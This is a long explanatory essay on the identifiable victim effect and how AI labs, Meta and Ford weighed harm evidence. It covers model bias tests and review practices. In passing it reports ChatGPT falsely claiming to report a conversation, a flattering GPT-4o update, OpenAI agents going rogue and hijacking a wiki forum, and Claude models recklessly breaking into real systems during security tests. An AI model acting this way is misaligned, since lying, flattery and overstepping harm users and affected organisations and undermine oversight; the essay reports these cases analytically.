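However, Gioia wrote almost 20 years later, and as a scholar of how people think in organizations he may have been inclined to find a script. He might also have voted with his colleagues because he was new and wanted to fit in. The vote may even have been defensible. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz argued in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the Pinto was about as safe overall as other small cars of its time, although it did worse in fires after rear-end collisions. If Schwartz is right, one horrifying wreck was a poor guide to how dangerous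 the car was. Gioia, though, came to believe that Ford was obliged to recall it.

### A daughter's experiences and a survey

Gioia had little evidence beyond the wreck, but Arturo Béjar, an engineer at Meta, had a large survey as well as a victim in his own family. He had led work on user safety at Facebook until 2015. He told a US Senate subcommittee in November 2023 that his daughter joined Instagram at 14 and began to receive unwanted sexual advances and harassment, and that reporting them to the company did not help. Béjar returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team.

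The team asked users about their bad experiences in the previous week. About 13% of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances. In October 2021 Béjar sent Meta's most senior leaders an email that combined such findings with his daughter's experiences. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, did not reply. Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, replied, expressing sympathy for his daughter, and the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, met with him. Béjar testified that the company still failed to act on the problem.

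Part of the difficulty was that Meta tracked how often people saw content that broke its rules, which happened very rarely. Many of the messages that upset teenagers broke no rule, so the company could meet its targets while one young teenager in eight had this experience every week. Béjar had brought his managers both a vivid case and a rate, as a careful reader might recommend, but neither counted toward any goal they had to meet. As a consultant, he couldn't change those goals.

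Meta disputed that it had ignored the evidence. Its spokesman Andy Stone said surveys like Béjar's had led the company to create features such as warnings on hurtful comments, and that it had introduced more than 30 tools for teenagers and their families. Both accounts could be true, since a company can add tools without changing how it defines success.

In September 2024 Instagram began moving teenagers into accounts that are private by default and limit who can message them. This change to its standing rules addressed Béjar's main complaint. But dozens of states had already sued Meta over harm to young people, so we can't conclude that his story, data or testimony caused the change.

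### What happened to warnings inside AI labs

Several former OpenAI employees say the company did not take safety seriously enough. The best-known complaint came from Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on how to control future AI systems and resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," and said his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Altman replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes this exchange as evidence that the company knew of the danger and failed to follow through, a claim not yet proven in court.

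David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken," according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* by Digital Market Reports (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

Tim Marple worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, before the Tumbler Ridge debate, so he can describe how such teams work but not how that decision was made. He told Bond that only people who profit from the technology examine AI companies' safety systems, and he wants the law to require companies to report violent threats. This would move some of the authority to decide outside the company, but the law would still need a threshold for reporting, with the same trade-off between missing attackers and reporting harmless people.

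Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, describes a case where a warning apparently never reached anyone with authority. After weeks of talking to ChatGPT, a Canadian user named Allan Brooks came to believe he had made a revolutionary discovery in mathematics. When he realized this was a delusion, ChatGPT told him it was reporting the conversation to OpenAI, which it could not do. According to Futurism, Brooks then tried to report his experience to the company himself, without success. Adler recommended that OpenAI staff its support teams with people trained to handle such experiences, and said the company's own safety tools could easily have flagged the conversation. Brooks was an identified victim offering a detailed account, and a better route for reports might have helped more than a more sympathetic engineer.

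Adler has also described a time when OpenAI did respond. In a New York Times essay in October 2025, he recalled leading the product safety team in 2021, when it found that a customer's text adventure game was producing violent sexual stories, some involving children. After months of debate, OpenAI adopted the 2021 ban on adult content, which also followed its staff's argument over Replika. The ban was probably easier to adopt than a similar one would be today, because OpenAI then sold its models to a limited number of developers and had no chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

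Executives have also defended how their companies treat such evidence. Kwon said that OpenAI's investigators know they may have to make a decision "they'll think about for the rest of their lives," and that he thinks about the victims of Tumbler Ridge every day. He was defending the company against lawsuits from the victims' families, but what he said is believable. It also fits the evidence from Ford and Meta that people can care about victims and still apply or defend the rule that failed to protect them.

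Employees who resign and speak out are an unrepresentative sample of those who raise warnings. Suppose a lab acts on 90 of every 100 warnings from its staff, and half of the ten people it turns down quit and complain publicly. The public will hear five stories of ignored warnings and probably none about the 90 that worked, because an employee whose warning worked has little reason to call a reporter and may have signed a confidentiality agreement. Journalists and lawyers add to this bias by looking for warnings that came before a disaster.

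Staff silence is also weak evidence that a lab listens. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it and could threaten to take back valuable shares if they refused. Current employees who praise their company's safety work also have salaries and shares to protect. The public accounts therefore show that warnings sometimes fail, and roughly at which step, but not how often.

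## Harms that have no identifiable victim

Many harms from AI have no publicly named victims like Adam Raine or the people killed in Tumbler Ridge, because the damage to each person is small, nobody can trace it to the AI, or it hasn't happened yet. Stories about named victims can draw effort away from these harms. However, some of the most worried people at AI labs fear human extinction, which has no victims so far, so people can care about a harm without an identified victim.

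### What 0.01% of users can hide

Suppose an update to a chatbot makes 0.01% of its 800 million weekly users, or 80,000 people, sleep badly for a week. Few of them will suspect the chatbot, and none will hire a lawyer. The lab will probably give far more attention to the death of one named person with a grieving family. That may be the right priority, because a death is so much worse than a week of bad sleep.

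The same priority is harder to defend if the hidden harm is more serious. Suppose instead that the update raises each of these people's risk of suicide over the next year by one in 10,000, causing eight more deaths on average. About 11 people in a group this size would die by suicide anyway, at roughly the US rate, and nobody could tell which eight of the 19 deaths the update had caused. The chance that it caused any particular death would be 8 in 19, or 42%. Civil courts usually require proof that a product more likely than not caused the harm, so a family with no other evidence would lose.

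A lab that ignored individual stories and looked only at totals could miss this harm too, because it wouldn't know which 80,000 users to examine. At the same rate, more than 100,000 of its 800 million users would die by suicide in a year, and that number could vary by several hundred through chance alone, so nobody would notice eight more.

Reading one conversation in which the harm occurred might work better. Millions of users talk to copies of the same model, so a failure in one conversation can easily recur in others. For example, OpenAI's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which could affect anyone who talks to ChatGPT for hours. A named case is worth following if it exposes a general fault like this. Engineers can check by replaying the conversation with different details and wording. If the model fails in 200 of 1,000 variations, they have found a problem worth fixing, whoever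 the original victim was.

Responding to a vivid case is a mistake if the remedy hurts more people than it helps. Suppose a man dies after a chatbot gives him the wrong dose of a medicine, and the lab makes the model refuse all questions about doses. If the model had also been warning 50 people a week not to take a dangerous amount, those warnings would stop. Some of those people might die, and their families would never know that a chatbot could have prevented it. Even a harmless remedy can be a mistake if it prevents one death but takes a month in which engineers could have prevented several.

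### Should the victim we can see count for more?

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom says he thinks mistakes like these are typical of empathy, which he defines as feeling what someone else feels. He compares it to a spotlight, which shows one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. One of his examples is Willie Horton, a convicted murderer who failed to return from a weekend release from a Massachusetts prison in 1986, then raped a woman and attacked her fiancé. Public anger helped end such releases for murderers. But Bloom cites evidence that the release program had reduced reoffending overall. If so, ending it would lead to more crimes, and nobody could tell which victims would otherwise have been safe.

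The evidence about the program may be misleading, because prisons presumably released the prisoners they trusted most. The argument still applies to any policy that prevents more harm than it causes. Bloom wants people to care about others' welfare and use reason to decide how to help, without having to share their pain.

Health services face a similar dispute. In 1986 the ethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" for the urge to save an identifiable person from death whatever the cost. Critics object that a hospital that spends money on one dying patient can't spend it on several others who would live longer. NICE, the body that judges which treatments are worth paying for in England's National Health Service, consulted a panel of citizens about the rule in 2006. Most supported some version of it, but NICE declined to adopt it because other patients might then go without care.

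Some philosophers think the urge to rescue has some justification. Suppose a mining company can dig out one trapped miner or buy equipment that will cut each of a million workers' risk of death by one in 500,000. The equipment would save two lives on average. But the trapped miner will certainly die without help, while each of the others would lose only a tiny improvement in their chances. If the company has to justify its choice to each person separately, the miner has the strongest complaint. Johann Frick has defended comparing claims this way. The usual reply is that two workers will die without the equipment, and their deaths will be just as bad as the miner's even though nobody can name them today.

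This defense fits only some of the cases a lab sees. A user who is describing a suicide plan right now is like the trapped miner, and a lab that can get him help has a strong reason to do so. But nobody can rescue a user who has already died, and a safer model would mostly protect statistical victims.

A more practical defense of emotion is that people can learn from numbers where help is needed and still not want to give any. The psychologist Paul Slovic has argued that statistics about mass deaths fail to move people because they arouse no feeling. He thinks our feelings respond so poorly to large numbers that we need laws and institutions, rather than moving stories, to make governments act against genocide. He and Bloom would agree about a lot. The remaining question is whether reasoning alone can get people to act, and some AI researchers seem to show that it can.

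### Researchers who fear a disaster with no victims yet

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely fear their technology "could kill us all" before the decade is over. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that he considered the risk from current models low but worried about superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems start improving themselves.

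Coxon also made a financial sacrifice. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity was due to vest. His decision suggests that people don't have to see a victim before they will give something up.

Evidence about what AI can do seems to be what persuades people like this. In Big Technology (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes his work at the Chinese company Baidu about ten years earlier. His team found that a speech recognition system improved predictably as they made it larger. "It had a big impact on me, because I saw these very smooth trends," he said. His colleague Jack Clark said that Amodei became more interested in safety because he assumed the technology would work, and that anyone who expects a machine to be as smart as a person will worry about what it might do. So a graph helped turn a researcher's attention to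 safety, even though graphs are supposed to have little emotional effect.

Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, has described being struck by a Google model that could explain why a joke was funny. The experience was vivid but involved no victim. Most of the technical surprises in Hagtvedt and colleagues' interviews made AI developers more enthusiastic, but this one had the opposite effect on Hinton.

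Still, extinction may be less distant from these researchers than it seems. An engineer who reads that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania can be fairly sure she isn't one of them, but if AI kills everyone, she will die too, along with her children and friends. Coxon wrote that AI could kill "us". His resignation is therefore good evidence that people can act without an identified victim, but weaker evidence that moral distance makes no difference.

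Safety researchers are also unusual, since many chose the job because they already worried about these risks. Their fears are weak evidence about an engineer who joined a lab to build a better coding tool. People with the same fear can also make different decisions. Coxon left, while Hubinger stayed and said he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

The labs' rules may be better evidence than individual employees' fears. In 2023 both Anthropic and OpenAI published policies for testing whether their models could contribute to catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and for holding back models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests only in October 2025, after the Raines sued. The labs therefore had rules for hypothetical disasters before they had some of their rules for harms to real users. The catastrophe policies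 require little of a company until a model becomes dangerous enough to trigger them, and they can reassure governments, but sympathy for identified victims can't have been the reason for them.

This order may have had a drawback. When OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update, the safety tests that could have stopped the launch focused mostly on malicious users. Staff who concentrate on how a model might help a terrorist can overlook how it affects a lonely man who talks to it all night.

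Coxon's post had over 115 million views by the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours. It argues that the response differed from that to earlier warnings partly because current Anthropic staff publicly agreed with Coxon. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) adds that attention grew further when the chief executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Because there was no victim, the public seems to have responded to who was giving the warning.

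A future catastrophe has no identifiable victims yet, so campaigners who want to depict one have to invent one. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study of stories about AI risks, in which the most compelling story featured an individual victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. But on average, readers rated stories about individuals as less vivid than stories about groups. This is evidence against the identifiable victim effect, although the post presents it as support.

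### When a death is an argument for speed

Vivid stories can also make people want AI to develop faster. Amodei's father, Riccardo, died in 2006 after a long struggle with a rare illness. Amodei, then a graduate student at Princeton, switched from theoretical physics to biology to work on human disease. According to Big Technology, a breakthrough within four years turned the illness from 50% fatal to 95% curable, which means about 45 more of every 100 patients would survive.

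Amodei told Big Technology that whoever developed the cure for his father's illness had saved many people but "could have saved even more". He becomes angry when people call him a "doomer" who wants to slow AI down, because he knows from his father's death how much harm a delay of a few years can do. Fortune (2025) reports that the experience taught him "the urgency of solving the relevant problems". He came to see AI as the only technology that could handle the complexity of biology.

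His father's death doesn't fully explain Dario Amodei's views on delay, which someone without such a loss could also hold. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, an interview from before the September 2026 calls for a slowdown, he said he was not an advocate of pausing AI, mainly because he thought it was impossible. He expected rival countries to keep building it and investors with trillions of dollars at stake to resist a pause. He also said that we shouldn't take "idle chances" with dangers that could threaten civilization.

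Identified victims may bias the debate over the pace of AI development toward speed. The people a delay would harm and the people it would protect are both statistical victims today. But almost everyone knows somebody who died of a disease that better medicine might have cured, so supporters of speed can point to real people who resemble the ones they want to save. Supporters of delay can't point to anyone who died because superintelligence escaped human control.

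People with a personal stake in faster cures don't always reach the same conclusion about AI. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, a June 2026 essay in The Atlantic, the AI researcher Emma Pierson writes that she carries a mutation that puts her at high risk of cancer. She would benefit from a faster cure but still hopes for slower AI progress, partly because she doubts AI will cure cancer as quickly as the heads of AI labs expect. A chess program can play itself endlessly, but cancer researchers have limited data and must wait for clinical trial results. She and Amodei both have strong personal reasons to want cures, so their disagreement is probably more about how much faster AI can deliver them and how dangerous AI is.

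The case for speed can also rest on numbers. The mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes a paper that compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and points out that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Even on the very generous assumption that superintelligence would prevent all these deaths from the day it arrived, and counting only the lives of people alive now, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. That is less than a tenth of the risk that Hubinger estimates. The calculation ignores people's ages and all future generations, and nobody knows how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. But it shows that the two sides need to argue about the size of that reduction, which a story about one patient can't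 show.

### Do language models have the same bias?

Anthropic's Clio already uses a language model to summarize users' conversations, and labs could use models to sort reports of harm in a similar way. If these models favor identified victims, they could pass that bias on to the staff who read their summaries. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) tested 16 models from nine companies in ten experiments with almost 52,000 trials. Most of the experiments adapted the charity studies described earlier. In the basic version, a model read about either a named child or millions of people facing a food crisis, then chose how much of an imaginary $5 to donate.

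On average, the models gave $4.06 to the identified child and $3.79 to the statistical victims. Measured relative to how much individual responses vary, this gap is a Cohen's d of 0.22, compared with about 0.10 for a single human victim in Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis. Raiyan describes the models' bias as about twice as large as the human bias in the abstract, but as comparable to it in the conclusion. Neither description is right if the human effect is close to zero, as the larger recent studies suggest.

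Individual models also varied widely around the average. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 strongly favored the child (d = 1.56), while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave more to the statistical victims (d = −0.85). Training may explain part of this variation. A version of Meta's Llama 3 trained to follow instructions showed a much larger bias than the version without that training (1.38 against 0.47), though the two may differ in other ways.

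Raiyan also varied how the models reasoned before answering:

| Instruction to the model | Average gift to identified victim | Average gift to statistical victims | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Think about cost-effectiveness | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Asking a model to think step by step or consider the victims' feelings made the bias toward identified victims worse, and only the instruction about cost-effectiveness removed it. Raiyan suspects that each reasoning step reinforced the story's emotional tone, but did not check this against what the models wrote. Teaching the models about the bias didn't help either, because they gave the identified child as much as before and the statistical victims less.

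When Raiyan varied the number of victims, average gifts fell from $3.29 for one person to $2.38 for three million. This result could matter more for sorting incidents, since a model that behaved this way at a lab might give a problem lower priority because it affected more users.

However, these experiments may show how models imitate people rather than how they set priorities. In nine of the ten, the instructions told the model that it was a participant in a behavioral economics study and should answer as a person would. The materials also used Rokia, the girl from the 2007 experiments, and the models correctly defined the identifiable victim effect about 94% of the time. Some models may therefore have recognized the experiment and given the expected answer. None of the models had to rank reports of harm, and labs have since released newer ones.

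*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models tended to rate a person's moral character higher if that person was a victim. The increase ranged from 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale, with the low end close to the human result. A model that summarizes a user's complaint might therefore make the user seem more blameless than the conversation shows. Dawtry and colleagues' participants, by contrast, tended to distance themselves from victims.

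Because the bias differs so much between models, a lab would have to test the one it uses. It could give the model two versions of the same incident report, one with the user's name and life story and one without, and compare the model's urgency ratings. It should also compare the ratings for an incident that affects ten users and an otherwise identical one that affects 80,000.

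## Ways to put harm in front of decision-makers, and how to test them

Airlines, hospitals and NASA have tried to keep their staff aware of past harm, and AI labs could copy some of their methods. Some only show people the harm, while others also require them to act on it. Researchers have evaluated very few of these methods, so a lab that wants to know whether one works will probably have to run its own trial.

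### Wreckage on display

On August 12, 1985, a Japan Airlines jumbo jet crashed into a mountain, killing 520 of the 524 people on board. Since 2006 the airline has displayed parts of the plane near Tokyo's Haneda Airport, along with watches that stopped on impact and farewell messages passengers wrote before the crash. Rosenkrans (2009), in *Precious Lives (Expanded Version)*, reports that every new employee must tour the display, whatever their job. About 70% of staff had done so by then, including nearly all the pilots, flight attendants and maintenance technicians.

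The exhibits also explain the accident. Seven years earlier, Boeing had wrongly repaired the rear pressure bulkhead, the wall that seals the cabin from the tail. The repair put too much load on one row of rivets, and a crack spread from that row until the bulkhead burst. A mechanic on the tour learns about the people who died and the kind of mistake that caused their deaths. After the Minab strike, Anthropic's staff could learn only about the victims.

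The evidence that the museum works is anecdotal. Its director recalled a technician who had thought his job was to maintain a machine and now saw it as protecting passengers' lives. The airline's accident record can't show whether the museum works, because the airline had already gone more than 20 years without a fatal crash when the museum opened. Even a fall in minor incidents could have several causes, because the government had ordered improvements in 2005 after a series of errors, and the airline set up a large new safety division as well as the museum.

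Tours originally ended with the victims' belongings, and some employees said they might lose confidence in their work. In January 2008 the airline added a room about four accidents in which people had done their jobs well and limited the damage. A lab that shows staff a harmed user could also end with a case in which a safeguard worked.

All Nippon Airways, a rival airline, asks visitors to its center to do more. They see wreckage from a 1971 collision that killed 162 people, declare how they will work safely, and talk with colleagues about mistakes they have made. *Activities to foster positive safety culture* (2024), a paper Japan presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, describes both airlines' centers but includes no evidence that they changed how employees work.

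Runway Girl Network points out that Boeing opened a similar center in 2017, almost a year before the Lion Air crash that began the 737 MAX crisis. This is weak evidence against such museums, because regulators had already certified the MAX before the center opened. But it does show that a company can have both a museum and a dangerous product. Many Boeing employees also work thousands of miles from the exhibits.

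NASA kept the wreckage of its earlier disasters out of sight, but it has let employees see debris from the space shuttle Columbia, which broke apart in 2003, killing seven astronauts. NASA stored the recovered debris, about 40% of the vehicle, in a room at Kennedy Space Center. The debris program took on teaching staff only a couple of years before 2018, according to collectSPACE (2018). Employees could tour the room until NASA replaced the tours with a new learning center, collectSPACE (2025) reports. In February 2026, staff at Johnson Space Center could see some of the debris during a series of talks, including one by Erickson (2026), in *NASA Talks*, on the accident's causes. NASA doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of the tours, the learning center or the talks.

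A lab can use other organizations' accidents to teach staff how safety decisions go wrong, without waiting for its own product to harm someone. According to a 2003 US Department of Energy presentation, Naval Reactors, which oversees the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, had trained over 5,000 people in the lessons of the 1986 Challenger disaster, while NASA at the time had no formal training on its own past accidents. However, the Google employees who tried Farsight were less interested in other companies' incidents.

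### Patient stories at board meetings

Hospital boards resemble a lab's leaders more than mechanics do, because they set goals and budgets. Some boards in England's National Health Service (NHS) hear a patient's story at their meetings. *Using patient stories with boards* (Clarke, 2010), a guide for NHS leaders, recommends stories from the hospital's own patients, because leaders who read about harm elsewhere often feel that it couldn't happen to them. One hospital in the guide reported that its board now discussed safety in more detail, and that a story "focuses their minds for the day." Even if that is true, the effect would need to last longer at a lab, where most safety work takes much more than a day.

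For *Decentring patient safety governance*, Freeman, Mannion and colleagues interviewed 57 directors and eight governors of four English hospital trusts, and watched four board meetings at each. Only one of the boards opened every meeting with a patient's story. Many of its members found this helpful, but some worried about the stories' emotional power and the lack of time to discuss what they meant for the hospital's services. At another trust, a director asked, "Where is the learning?" and complained that a story could take up to 45 minutes without making any difference to the patient.

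The trust that used stories had won awards for quality and safety. But its directors also visited wards regularly and worked hard on methods for improving care, so we can't attribute the awards to the stories.

In *From Financial to Clinical?*, Carter, Sigala and colleagues analyzed recordings of six board meetings at three trusts. They found patient stories powerful, but directors used them to support conflicting views, and financial arguments were more persuasive. Directors without clinical jobs were more willing to discuss complaints as performance data than as failures of care. Boards also spent longer on safety when it came early on the agenda. If a lab presents a user's story after the revenue forecast, the story will probably have little effect.

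Some evidence links certain hospital board practices to better care. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*, a systematic review, summarizes a 2009 study of 490 American hospitals by Jiang and colleagues. Hospitals that tied executives' performance evaluations to quality and safety had lower mortality, adjusted for how sick patients were, than other hospitals (6.6 compared with 7.6 on the study's measure). Mortality was also lower at hospitals whose boards had a quality committee or used a dashboard of safety measures. But it wasn't significantly different at hospitals that told the board how they had responded to adverse events (7.0, compared with 6.6 at those that did not).

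Well-run hospitals may adopt these habits and also have lower mortality for other reasons. Still, the pattern fits Béjar's experience at Meta, where neither his daughter's story nor his survey counted toward a goal that managers had to meet.

Trainers have also used stories to teach doctors. Cooper, Hatfield and Yeomans (2019), in *Animated stories of medical error as a means of teaching undergraduates*, showed 200 medical students animations of junior doctors' serious incidents and near misses, then gave them a questionnaire. *A randomised controlled trial of patient led training in medical education* sets out a stronger design, in which researchers randomly assign groups of junior doctors to training led by patients who have experienced a safety incident. Its main aims are to make doctors more aware of safety and have them reflect on their attitudes, but achieving these aims would not show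 that fewer patients came to harm.

Story programs can also be fragile. In 2019 an NHS trust invited patients and researchers to redesign how its board heard and responded to stories. According to *Part of the team* (2023), the hospital later withdrew, partly because of Covid-19 and changes in key staff.

### Attaching a duty to what people see

A user-harm review is a regular meeting in which staff examine individual cases of harm to users and decide what to change. Its members would have much more influence if they could stop a release until someone fixed the problem. OpenAI promised in 2025 to let testers' impressions block a launch, and said it would explicitly approve a model's behavior before each release. But no leading lab appears to have described a regular review of real users' cases with the power to stop a release.

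A veto can make reviewers too cautious, because people may blame a reviewer for approving a model that hurts someone, but hardly anyone will blame her for delaying one that would have helped people. A lab could let its chief executive overrule her, but only with written reasons. In the dispute over Tumbler Ridge, a record like this would have shown who decided not to call the police and whether they went against the investigators' advice.

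Labs could also place clinicians in product teams. A psychiatrist who sits with the engineers could object to a feature while they are still designing it, whereas an outside adviser may see only the finished version. OpenAI has described working with many clinicians, but mostly on advice and testing. More than 80 licensed experts helped develop the test in OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which covers emergencies as well as everyday conversations, such as those about a difficult relationship. Writing a test gives clinicians influence over what a company measures, but not over what it launches. Nobody seems to have compared product teams with and without clinicians.

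Meetings with affected families are the most vivid option, but the closest evidence is discouraging. American courts often send drunk drivers to victim impact panels, where injured people and bereaved relatives describe what happened to them. Woodall, Delaney and colleagues randomly assigned 833 convicted drivers in New Mexico to a standard course or to the same course plus a panel (*A Randomized Trial of Victim Impact Panels' DWI Deterrence Effectiveness*). Right after the program, the panel group reported less drinking and less drunk driving, but a year later the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

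After two years, the drivers who had attended a panel averaged slightly more arrests for drunk driving, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = .058). Their odds of two or more new arrests were about twice as high. The increase in traffic convictions appeared only among drivers with earlier offenses. Woodall and colleagues suggest that some drivers felt attacked, although the speakers told them they had made a bad decision and were not bad people.

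The researchers tested many outcomes, so chance could explain some of these results, and evaluations without random assignment have sometimes found fewer rearrests. Drunk drivers are also very different from engineers, since many have a drinking problem and courts make them attend. But the trial shows that people can report better behavior immediately after meeting victims and not keep it up, so how moved a lab's staff are on the day a family visits is not a good measure of whether the visit worked.

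An expert council requires less of victims, since its members speak on their behalf. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group that included psychologists and specialists in how technology affects young people. OpenAI had already consulted some of them about which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents whose teenager may be in distress. The council only advises, and the company wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make."

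The council's influence faced a test in January 2026, when OpenAI briefed members on "adult mode", the erotic conversations Altman had announced the previous October. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that the members unanimously objected, fearing that users would become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get around the age checks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, one member cited users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach." At one point OpenAI's age-check software was classifying about 12% of underage users as adults.

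OpenAI kept working on adult mode but shelved it indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists the advisers among those who objected. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* says that criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were reportedly decisive, and that the feature would have added little to OpenAI's business. The council may have strengthened the case of employees who already had doubts, but its unanimous warning, which referred to real deaths, did not end the project at once.

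Hospitals have more experience with advisory groups, but they have rarely measured the results well. *The impact of patient advisors on healthcare outcomes* describes a Seattle hospital that credited its patient committees with reducing falls and medical errors but didn't report the numbers. Another hospital attributed a 62% drop in medical errors to a redesign of its building that involved patients, but the new building might have reduced errors even if patients hadn't helped plan it.

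### Published incidents and reporting laws

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, misbehaving. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the six cases OpenAI released in September were the first under a new disclosure framework.

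A published review gives engineers a record of what the model did, which a bereaved family usually can't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), for example, covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. Engineers can respond by checking the connections before each test and by training models to stop when they see such evidence, neither of which requires engineers to feel sorry for anyone.

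Voluntary reviews are weak because the company chooses what to publish and when. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*). One incident can affect many organizations, so this figure doesn't show that OpenAI was hiding dozens of cases.

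Reporting laws take some of this choice away. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. The definition covers only injuries or deaths that follow from tampering with, stealing or losing control of a model, harm from catastrophic risks, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. The law defines catastrophic risks as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A teenager's suicide after months of talking to a chatbot would probably not qualify as a critical safety incident.

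The European Union's AI Act covers more of the harm to individual users. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents, including deaths that an AI system directly or indirectly caused, without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives companies ten days to report a death after learning that their model was involved. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models with fines.

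These laws require someone at a lab to decide whether a case is reportable, even if nobody there is moved by it. But a compliance officer could write the report without any engineer reading it, and California keeps the reports it receives confidential. A lab could make more use of these reports by sending each one to the team that built the feature and asking for a reply.

### How to run a user-harm review

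A lab could hold an hour-long review of cases of harm to users every two weeks for the people who decide what goes into the next release. If managers choose the cases, the review will mostly cover users who are suing, have gone to the press or write well. The lab can instead draw cases at random, much as Clarke suggests inviting a random selection of patients as one way for hospitals to find stories.

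However, a simple random draw can miss rare problems. Suppose software flags 5,000 conversations in a month and 100 of them involve possible psychosis. Ten conversations drawn at random would have an 82% chance of including none of the 100. The lab should instead draw a fixed number from each type of harm. It should also include some complaints and some long conversations that the software didn't flag, because otherwise reviewers will never see what the software misses. One case could come from the news, so that staff can discuss it without letting it take over the meeting.

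Staff should see each case alongside a measure of how common the harm is. For a user who became delusional, this would include how many similar conversations the lab found, whether the number is rising, and how often the detection software is wrong. The 2007 charity experiments suggest that statistics can weaken a story's effect, but a lab wants its staff to respond in proportion to the problem, not as strongly as possible. The team could discuss the one user before seeing the rate, as in unit asking.

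*Implementation Methods and Research for a Post-truth World with Growing Inequities* recommends four questions for hospital staff who have just heard a patient's story. They ask how staff would feel if this happened to someone they love, whether it could happen to their other patients, how they could find out how many people have had similar experiences, and how much of it was due to the system rather than to careless individuals. The questions lead from one person to the number affected and then to the cause. The recommendation rests on its author's experience, not a trial.

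Users who were harmed deserve a say in whether lab staff discuss what happened to them. Clarke advises hospitals to treat a story as the patient's property, explain exactly how they will use it, and let the patient withdraw at any time. One hospital in the guide waits for the inquest before it uses a story about a death. A lab could follow the same rules with users it can contact. For other users, it could remove names, places and other revealing details. The person is still an identified victim even without a name. The lab should keep the model's replies word for word wherever privacy allows, because engineers have to fix those replies.

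Lawyers may object that plaintiffs could obtain the notes. A 2005 federal law lets American hospitals keep some safety reviews confidential, but AI labs don't appear to have similar protection. The lab will have to decide whether the reviews are worth the legal risk.

For every case, the team should name an owner, set a deadline and choose a test that would show whether the fix works. If the team decides to do nothing, someone should record why. The next meeting should begin with overdue fixes and the reasons for the delay, because Clarke warns that people come to see stories as a waste of time when they lead to no action. An hour is probably enough for two cases, which would avoid the complaint on the English board that members had too little time to discuss what a story implied. Any user who asked to hear the outcome should get a reply.

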